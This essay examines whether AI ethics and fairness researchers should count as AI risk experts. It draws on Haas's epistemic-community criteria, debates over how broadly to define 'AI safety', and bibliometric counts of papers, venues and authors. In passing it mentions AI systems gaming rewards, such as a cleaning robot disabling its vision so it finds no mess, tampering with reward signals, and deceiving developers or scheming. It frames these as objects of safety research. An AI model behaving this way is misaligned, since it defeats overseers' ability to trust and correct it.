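# Do AI ethics and fairness researchers count as AI risk experts?

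## The decision and the two research communities it concerns

Two groups of researchers study the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of their technical work is called alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims that people actually have for it. AI ethics researchers work mainly on bias, fairness, privacy, labour, accountability and power in AI systems. Anyone choosing AI risk experts for a study, survey or panel has to decide whether ethics researchers count, and people decide differently.

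A political scientist might ask whether experts on AI risk form an epistemic community, a term from international relations for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. Agreement is much easier to find if ethics researchers are left out, because including them means looking for it across two literatures that developed separately. The choice also affects surveys of "expert opinion" on the dangers of AI, since the average answer depends on who gets the questionnaire. An official filling a dozen seats on an advisory panel faces a trade-off, because each seat given to a specialist in discrimination is unavailable to a specialist in loss of control (the situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system).

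They do not all need the same list. The official may not care whether the panel's members agree, and may even prefer that they don't, but the political scientist's only question is whether the people on the list agree.

### AI ethics research

The ethics field took shape in workshops in the mid-2010s. The best known, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, had been running for about four years when it and several smaller workshops led to a full conference, now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT). The conference first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and an expected audience of over 450. From the start it brought together computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists.

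The two papers that won prizes that year give a fair idea of the range of this research. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson studied classifiers, programs that sort cases into one of two classes. They quantified mathematically how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer, and supplied an algorithm for making the trade. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues examined the fairness of a risk-prediction model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had introduced to help child-protection hotline staff screen reports of maltreatment. They combined statistics with an account of the social context. A great deal of ethics research resembles this second paper, in that researchers study a system already in use and ask which of the people subject to its decisions bear its errors.

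*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, which is why many of its papers contain no computation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for instance, compares three manifesto-type texts about AI, one each from people who fear an existential catastrophe, people who want faster development, and critical scholars who point to surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias.

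That paper appeared at the field's other main venue, AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which also began in February 2018. AIES was more mixed than FAccT at the start. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, the announcement of the first meeting, invited work on fairness and on AI's effect on the workforce, as well as on value alignment, "Controlling AI" and human-level AI. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors, both of which are much closer to AI safety. A rule that counted every AIES author as an ethics researcher would probably have included some safety researchers that year.

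### AI safety research

AI safety began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so research on aligning it had to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, predicting that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and humanity would die. A community formed around such ideas from the early 2000s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) connects this community with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

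*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers specific problems to work on. It set superintelligence aside and focused on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from badly designed systems. It named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It cannot ask people about every object before throwing it out. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, and habits it learned in the office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

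The vase example illustrates this research. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a room holds too many things the robot could damage to list them all. The designer could instead penalize change in general, using the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀. But this gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes made by other people in the room. A better penalty compares the present state with the state the room would have reached if the robot had acted passively, which leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. But acting passively is hard to define. A robot that stops while carrying a heavy box, for example, is not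 passive in any useful sense. Amodei and colleagues make several further proposals and find difficulties with those too.

Much safety research still works by describing a way a system could go wrong, ideally before the failure is widespread, making the description precise enough to test, and trying a remedy. The failures under study now include deception and scheming by models, as well as accidents such as a robot bumping into furniture.

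*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) does not draw a clean line between the two fields. Its introduction supports work on fairness and privacy but calls accidents "another class of problem". Near the end, it lists fairness and privacy under "Related Problems in Safety". The institutes associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky have a separate entry as the "Futurist Community", and Amodei and colleagues contrast their own empirical work with that community's more philosophical work. The meaning of "AI safety" remains unsettled. One simple definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine in *What Is AI Safety?*, covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

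The two fields also publish differently, which matters for drawing up a list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety. Safety researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and often share their newest work as preprints and as posts on forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

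To compare the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take the ethics papers straight from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES. For safety, they had to extend an earlier collection with papers from a list of laboratories and individuals, including Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. They ended with just under 1,800 papers on each side. The ethics list therefore depends on a choice of conferences, and the safety list largely on a choice of organisations. They also left out blog posts, so a safety researcher who writes only on forums would not appear.

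### Haas's four criteria

The political scientist's test comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas wanted to explain how governments coordinate policy on problems they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. He argued that officials facing this kind of uncertainty turn to specialists, whose account of causes and effects can shape how a government sees its own interests.

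An epistemic community, on this account, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

1. Values: principled beliefs that give the members a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs: conclusions, from their own analysis, about which practices produce the problem, and therefore about which policies would lead to which outcomes.
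3. Standards of validity: criteria, internal to the group, for weighing and validating knowledge.
4. A policy project: common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will gain.

Members of an epistemic community share both values and causal beliefs, whereas an interest group shares values but not causal beliefs, and a profession shares ways of explaining things but not values. Haas gives the example of economists, who as a whole are a profession, though the Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community. In the dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against them did not. If evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group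 would carry on.

Haas doesn't require unanimity, and he expects intense argument inside a community as new information comes in. In *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same issue of the journal, Adler (1992) describes the American experts behind nuclear arms control as several factions with enough common ground to stand together against intellectual and policy rivals. How much common ground is enough remains a matter of judgement. That judgement matters here because, on Adler's account, two camps that quarrel in public could still be factions of one community.

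### Who is a member?

Each of the four criteria is a claim about the members, so testing any of them requires first identifying who the members are. Haas lists the research steps in that order: identifying the members, determining their principled and causal beliefs, and then tracing what they did and whether it influenced decisions.

The danger is that the views being tested influence who is selected as an expert. Suppose 100 people study harm from AI, and 60 of them think the worst of it will come from systems that escape human control, while 40 think it will come from the companies and agencies that deploy the systems. A scholar who surveys all 100 finds a divided field. One who surveys only "people worried about loss of control" gets the 60 and finds complete agreement about the main danger, but that finding is worthless because the selection guaranteed it.

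Haas's own article allows this. Near the end, Haas suggests that a researcher could tell members from non-members by whether the key variables and equations in their models agree, which amounts to choosing people for their agreement. This is less of a problem for Haas, who mostly wanted to know whether such communities influence governments, because a researcher can pick out a like-minded group and still find that it had no influence. The method fails only when the question is whether the experts in a field agree in the first place.

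Writers on AI safety have come close to making the same mistake. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, makes membership depend on shared concerns and concludes that nobody can define the community precisely. That is reasonable as journalism, but if members are defined by their shared concerns, testing whether they share them would tell us nothing. Ahmed and colleagues are more careful. They start with overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects), then study how these people recruit, forecast, publish and award prizes. People can be interested in an idea without believing it, so some of what they report about the group is a finding rather than a result of how they defined it. But they treat AI ethics as a separate,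 parallel community from the start, so their study cannot show whether ethics researchers would have qualified.

Selection by belief can also happen by accident. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who were more familiar with the vocabulary tended to be more concerned about risk. A survey designer who used such terms to screen for expertise would therefore also select people who are more worried.

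People can also make the opposite error. Someone who wants to show that experts on AI risk agree on nothing can guarantee disagreement by defining the group widely enough.

The usual remedy is to choose members by criteria that can be checked without asking for their opinions. Haas suggests looking for experts whose names recur on delegations to intergovernmental meetings. This works for a historian but is less useful to an official appointing a panel, who would only be copying earlier officials' choices. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, puts more weight on professional ties: how a group selects and trains its members, how often they meet, and whether they share a culture. Research topics, publications and co-authors can also be checked without asking for opinions. None of this evidence is wholly independent of belief, because few people spend years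 studying deceptive AI systems if they think the danger is imaginary. But people who study the same topic can still disagree about causes and remedies, and a test needs to allow for that disagreement.

The researchers also have views on who belongs, and they have a stake in the answer. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) introduced the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to mark off other activities as non-science by attributing selected characteristics, such as certain methods or values, to science. Scientists stand to gain authority, careers and money from this, and Gieryn found that they describe science differently depending on whom they want to keep out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the same thing between the two AI fields, in arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and over which problems deserve funding. A scholar,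 survey designer or official who relies on one field's account of the other to decide who belongs to it is taking a position in that argument, even if they don't mean to.

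## Choosing a definition of AI safety and a test of expertise

Anyone choosing experts on AI risk must first decide what those experts should know about. AI safety can be defined broadly, as preventing or reducing any harm from AI systems, or narrowly, as preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Someone who studies racial bias in face recognition works on AI safety only under the broad definition.

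The definition can also change the answers that experts give. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined AI safety for the machine-learning researchers it surveyed as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Of the respondents, 68% wanted the field to give safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys defined the term differently, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the wording.

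### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition. They apply it to research projects rather than people and judge each project by its aim. They also count harm done while a system is being built, such as harm to the workers who label its data.

They first argue that the field does not follow its professed definition. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which governs how they actually use the word. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A widely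 cited paper defines safety research in machine learning with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

This is good evidence that prominent people and organisations use the narrow sense, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini picked the examples and did not measure how common the usage is. One example is doubtful. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read "AGI safety" as another name for all of AI safety, but Ngo may have chosen the term to refer to only part of it.

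They also object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the hazards of a designed system, estimate how likely each one is and suggest ways to reduce it. If AI safety required those methods, the field would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence and most work on governance.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say a good concept should explain why the research everyone already recognises as AI safety forms one field, and should help to reduce harm.

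Harding and Kirk-Giannini's explanatory argument starts from the fact that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Research on how a model computes its outputs, or how to make it resist hostile inputs, applies to both everyday and catastrophic harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Suppose two teams run similar experiments, and only one adds a paragraph connecting the results to future, more capable systems. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done AI safety research, and the people who write such paragraphs are mostly those who already accept the narrow definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reasonably call this gatekeeping. The argument works less well outside experimental research on models. A study of how scheduling software exhausts warehouse staff has almost nothing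 in common with a proof about whether rational agents seek power, apart from the goal of reducing harm.

In their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and experts only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second and third to prevent less harm than the first because they automatically pass over some useful work. They respond to the worry that research on catastrophe would suffer in the first community by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other research, though they suspect that it doesn't prevent more.

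The comparison nearly guarantees its result, because a community that always picks the most useful project cannot do better by adding a restriction. Real funders don't have a ranking of projects by usefulness. Nobody has an agreed figure for the chance of losing control of an AI system, whereas a biased hiring tool leaves records that an auditor can count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is easier to do and to assess on systems that exist, so a community that meant to rank by merit might drift towards whatever it could measure. A community that specialises also doesn't neglect the remaining work if someone else does it, just as cardiologists do not harm cancer patients by treating hearts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly reply that a government that convenes a panel of "AI safety experts" may not convene anyone else. That reply is weaker for a political scientist,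 whose list of experts has little effect on whom governments consult.

### How much the broad definition covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition of AI safety that counts every harm leaves out plenty of research on AI and society. They exclude much research on power and legitimacy, work that values transparency for its own sake, and work on accountability whose main aim is justice for people a system has already harmed. They also exclude research into the good that AI might do. Research that questions whether anyone can measure fairness at all often falls outside too, because safety research assumes that a given outcome is harmful and can be detected.

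These exclusions are awkward for anyone who adopts the broad definition in order to include ethics researchers, because power and accountability are two of the ethics field's main subjects. Applied strictly, the definition would admit a researcher who measures the error rates of a face-recognition system but might exclude one who asks what entitles the police to use it, and the same person could qualify with one paper but not with the next.

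The reply also doesn't address part of the complaint. A term can be clearly defined and still convey little information. A court that needs a witness on blood stains learns little from being told that someone is a "scientist". Under the broad definition, an AI safety expert might study toxic language, the pay of data workers or deceptive models, so anyone hiring the expert has to ask which.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, gives some idea of the range of AI safety research. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. They added papers traced from 11 influential ones and kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 candidates. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning models that fail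 on messy data. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes existential risk and agents that tamper with their own reward signal. According to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Tech Policy Press's summary of the review, only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that equating AI safety with existential risk misdescribes the research. They also think it is harmful, because it discourages researchers with other motives and gives people who doubt the existential arguments a reason to resist safety measures altogether.

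Their counts should be read with some care, though. They acknowledge that the review leaves out forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The word "robust" also brings in a lot of fairly ordinary statistics, including work by people who make classifiers cope with mislabelled data and might not consider themselves AI safety experts. More important here, the search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "accountable". The search still found some work on privacy and ethical principles, but it would find a typical FAccT paper on discrimination only if the paper contained one of the three safety words. The review is therefore strong evidence that safety research extends beyond existential risk into engineering, but much weaker evidence about whether it extends into ethics.

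### The case for a narrow term

People who want to keep the term narrow often complain that it has become too broad. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that the summit's declaration stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti makes a similar complaint in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, noting that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He compares this with the US workplace safety agency, which protects people from physical harm but isn't expected to prevent discrimination or layoffs.

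The comparison has some merit. Employment law already covers discrimination in hiring, whether by a manager or a program. No long-established body of law or profession deals with loss of control over AI, so the people who study it have a greater need for their own name.

A broad term can also hide conflicts between goals. A company that stores and reads its users' conversations may catch more misuse, but it also invades their privacy more. If "safety" covers both preventing misuse and protecting privacy, saying that this change made the system safer leaves out the loss of privacy. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a related danger, safetywashing, in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

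The history of the word "safety" gives limited support to a narrow definition of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a safe system is one without unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that definition, systemic injustice and existential risk are both late additions to "safety". They call this concept creep, a term from psychology for how words about harm widen over time; "bullying", for example, once referred only to children. They do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall. They see a benefit, because people who use a broad term have to spell out which harms they mean, but also a danger that the word could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue.

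Safety researchers are themselves partly responsible for how broadly "AI safety" is used. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger, a long-time member of the community concerned with existential risk, recalls that the community adopted the term around 2015. Krueger sees this as an attempt to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. The attempt worked well enough that members later popularised "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution. When Krueger joined the UK's AI Safety Institute as a research director, the other research director used "AI safety" rather than the newer term. Krueger thinks the wide use of "safety" is now politically harmful because it lets opponents of regulation dismiss worries about extinction or unemployment as "wokeness", but does not think the confusion has done great damage overall.

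Some critics on the ethics side do not want their work to be called AI safety. When Vice President Kamala Harris called in 2023 for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harm to individuals and communities, many people applauded. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was wary because the speech still tied policy to the idea of safe AI. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* describes how American controls on chip exports, which are mostly about competition with China, can also be treated as a safety measure.

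On balance, the narrow definition is more informative, though the broad one is fairer to technical work that serves both purposes. Whoever makes the list can avoid much of the disagreement by naming the harm. For example, "Experts on loss of control" is a clearer heading than "AI safety experts" under either definition.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Specifying the harm still does not settle whose expertise is relevant to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines real cases of three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed. Its example for safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial without doing damage, is the experimental Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Because test cars inevitably make mistakes,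 the car carried an operator, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. US investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, as designers of interruptible AI would want, but had come to rely on it too much to react. In another case, which concerns oversight, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million on an IBM Watson tool that drew on published studies and guidelines because privacy law barred it from using patients' records. When a new drug won approval based on results from only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, experts rewrote the lung cancer treatment guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

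Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that the designer means well. Netflix improved its recommendations by running a public contest with its subscribers' data, and the subscribers lost privacy as a result. The same decision caused both the gain and the harm, so making the system follow its designer's intentions more closely would not have prevented the harm.

Raji and Dobbe chose these cases because they fit their argument, and all of them involve systems that people had already built and tried, so investigators could work out afterwards what went wrong. Their advice to learn from real failures is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. But they are persuasive about the cases themselves, because a researcher who can define safe exploration mathematically may not know why managers at Uber neglected their own monitoring.

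In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a useful distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field's work, for instance by running its experiments. People with interactional expertise can't do that, but they have spent long enough among practitioners to follow the arguments and discuss them well. After Collins had spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a specialist's and could not reliably tell them apart. Contributory expertise doesn't require a degree. One of Collins and Evans's main examples, taken from research by Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northern England, whose land received fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The government's scientists needed the farmers' knowledge of how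 their sheep grazed, but largely ignored it.

An official might ask a researcher who audits hiring software about discrimination, incident reporting and loss of control. The auditor has contributory expertise on discrimination. If a program passes 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the auditor knows how to find out whether the gap comes from the training data, differences between the applicants or a requirement that the job does not need.

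An incident reporting system collects and shares information about failures. The auditor can help with part of the answer here. Rejected applicants seldom learn that a program rejected them, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most cases of discrimination. The auditor is likely to see this at once, but may not know what a regulator should record about a model that deceives its developers.

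The auditor can help with part of the question of loss of control. An official who asks about it also wants to know whether staff would notice a system misbehaving, and whether their managers would let them switch it off. An auditor who has watched recruiters accept a program's ranking without reading the applications has relevant evidence, of the same kind that Raji and Dobbe found in the Uber and Tesla crashes. The auditor should let someone else judge whether training could produce a model that hides its aims. The auditor could acquire interactional expertise in that subject, but only through long contact with people who do the research.

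Asked the same questions about discrimination, an alignment researcher can probably explain how a model picks up a bias from its training data and how further training might reduce it. That knowledge helps, but it doesn't establish whether a job needs the skill that a test measures, or what the law allows. On incident reporting, the alignment researcher can say what to record when a model fails, including near misses in which a safeguard stopped it. Someone who has run a reporting scheme in aviation or medicine would know more than either researcher about getting staff to admit mistakes.

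Alignment researchers have contributory expertise on loss of control, which means they can advance the research, not that they have a record of correct forecasts. Nobody has such a record, because nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control. Estimating its probability also requires predicting how companies and governments will behave, and alignment researchers may be guessing about that like anyone else.

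Some methods have moved between the fields, which makes it harder to sort researchers by field. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Blog Data & AI Ethics* credits interdisciplinary teams in "Responsible AI" with developing algorithmic audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute does such research itself, so it has an interest in making this claim, and the same post notes that red-teaming came from cybersecurity. But if the claim is even partly right, some ethics researchers have contributed to methods that safety researchers now use every day.

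An official can apply this fairly directly by writing down the panel's questions and then looking for people who can contribute to each. The political scientist's case is harder. Haas requires recognised expertise in a particular domain, and if the domain is every harm from AI, nobody has contributory expertise in the whole of it. Researchers could still form a community, as climate scientists do even though those who drill ice cores cannot all build ocean models. But the members would need enough interactional expertise to follow and judge one another's work. The narrow definition still includes some ethics researchers. The hiring auditor, for example, could contribute to work on how people supervise machines.

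### Whom earlier analysts counted

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied Haas's idea to about the broadest group possible. He counted researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, including people who analyse AI's effects without building it. His list of the community's new groups includes the workshop series that grew into FAccT and the AI Now Institute, a critical research centre, as well as OpenAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment.

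Belfield's verdict was favourable. He found that the community had shared causal beliefs, shared notions of validity and common policy projects, and he credited it with several successes between 2013 and 2019. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. At Google, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing a contract with the US Department of Defense, and the company then decided not to renew it. Belfield said it was uncertain whether the community would remain cohesive.

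The evidence for cohesion was weak even then. Belfield asserts in a single sentence that members share causal beliefs, and does not test this. The successes are joint actions, and people can sign the same letter for different reasons. Someone who signs a letter against autonomous weapons might blame biased software on bad data or on the company that sells it. Belfield's group also includes campaigners, whom Haas would often have placed in an interest group.

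*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, describes the AI safety movement as a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates. Kalish concluded that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence because competition between the two powers pushed its agenda aside. In the United States, early interest in safety regulation under President Biden gave way to pressure for deregulation. In China, the state supported ethical principles for AI but put ideological conformity and national security first.

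Belfield's optimism and Kalish's pessimism are mostly about influence, and a community can share every belief Haas requires and still fail to influence a government with other priorities. Both leaned towards saying that an epistemic community existed, although Belfield counted fairness researchers and campaigners and Kalish studied the safety movement. Ahmed and colleagues also call the safety community they studied an epistemic community. Because the term has been applied to such different groups, its use is little evidence of whether ethics and safety researchers agree with each other.

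## Sorting researchers by papers, venues and co-authors

A rule can sort researchers into the two groups by what they write about, where they publish, whom they write with, who employs them or what they call themselves. Each criterion puts some people in the wrong group.

### Topic

Topic is hard to use as a test of expertise because the two fields' subjects overlap. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks AI safety research worldwide. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects in real use. This includes a paper on removing bias from a hiring program, but not a paper about what fairness means, nor most work on privacy or the responsible production of training data. Within AI ethics, the definition therefore includes fairness engineers but excludes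 most philosophers and labour researchers.

Under this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's later page *AI safety* reports 11,829 US articles from 2019 to 2024, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, puts ethics and fairness in a separate class from AI safety. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It classed about 2,300 (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

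Even this narrower count depends on how a few large subjects are classified. Interpretability, the study of how a model computes its outputs, accounts for 657 of the post's safety papers, or 28%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats "transparency and explainability" and "security and safety" as separate categories. Someone who moved interpretability into a category like the first would remove more than a quarter of the safety papers without changing their view of ethics researchers.

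Keyword searches also miss papers that use unexpected words. Stanford HAI searched six conferences for "responsible AI", a label that covers both fields, and found 1,521 papers from 2025. Of these, 641 concerned security and safety and 462 concerned fairness and bias, with some papers in more than one category. But the keywords matched only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES. Much of what they missed is presumably ethics research, since both conferences focus on it.

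### The keyword score

Roytburg and Miller sorted both fields by topic in more detail, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The others are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. A language model then read each title and abstract and discarded papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

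When Roytburg and Miller tried the terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%, so the second step was necessary. The language model did much better, agreeing with two human annotators on more than 90% of a sample of 120 papers.

Each remaining paper then received a score:

score = *S* / (*S* + *E*)

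Here *S* is the number of safety terms that the paper matches and *E* is the number of ethics terms. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Suppose a paper's abstract contains the safety terms "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "guardrails" and the ethics term "hate speech". The paper scores 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 and is mixed, although most readers would call it a safety paper. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers together.

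Some of the terms sort papers oddly. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are safety terms but "transparency" is an ethics term, so a researcher who uses "interpretability" in one paper and "transparency" in the next is classed as mixed, even if both papers are on the same subject. "AI governance" counts towards ethics even in a paper about preventing a catastrophe. "Testing" and "validation" count towards safety, so a study that tests hiring software for racial bias can be classed as mixed.

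The safety category also covers more than work on catastrophic harm. In their instructions to the language model, Roytburg and Miller cited a method for making such models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of safety research. Many of the people they class as safety researchers may never have worked on severe or catastrophic harm.

Their counts still show how much depends on the line:

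| Who counts | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |
| Everyone except pure ethics | 3,483 | 13,426 | 3,561 |
| Pure safety only | 2,874 | 9,634 | 1,233 |

Dropping the pure ethics papers removes 2,959 of the 6,442, or 46%. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, dropping the pure ethics authors removes only 1,003, or 22%. Mixed authors are the largest group, at 2,328, or 51%, and dropping them as well cuts the list from 3,561 to 1,233. For people who publish regularly, the decision about mixed authors therefore matters more than the decision about pure ethics researchers.

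The 51% figure is lower than chance would produce, so researchers do specialise to some extent and the fields have not fully merged. If papers had gone to authors at random, about 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459², using the shares of pure safety and pure ethics papers), and the figure would be higher for authors with more papers. The 51% is also a little inflated, because a single stray word can make an author mixed. But only 9.5% of papers are mixed, so many of these authors have probably written separate papers on each side.

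### Venue

Selecting by conference avoids the problem of wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used this method for the ethics half of their 3,550 papers. FAccT is now large enough to supply a long list of names. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325.

The conference's organisers want it to be a "big tent", and the accepted papers are fairly varied. The largest group, 115 papers, is mainly about evaluating AI systems. Another 78 are about people's experiences and interactions with these systems, 40 are about power and practice, 32 are about how people develop and deploy systems, and law and normative questions have 30 each. Evaluation is also a large part of safety research, so a safety researcher could plausibly publish there.

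Some researchers concerned with existential risk from AI have published at FAccT. Ezell, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send a system questions and read its answers cannot examine it properly. The paper appeared at FAccT, where audits are a familiar subject. Its co-authors include Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and David Krueger, a member of the existential-risk community who recalled how it adopted the word "safety". Counting every FAccT author as an ethics researcher would misclassify all three.

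The opposite error, missing ethics researchers by looking only at FAccT and AIES, is much larger. After filtering, these two conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection. Even if all of those were pure ethics papers, more than half of the pure ethics papers (at least 1,610 of 2,959) appeared at other conferences. The search would miss many researchers who publish at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and who are probably more technical. That could matter if technical researchers in the two fields agree more than the others do.

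### Employer and self-description

Counting safety researchers by employer gives the smallest total. Organisations known for AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 staff worked in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Training fellowships expected another 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so the present number is probably higher, although not all the graduates will stay in the field.

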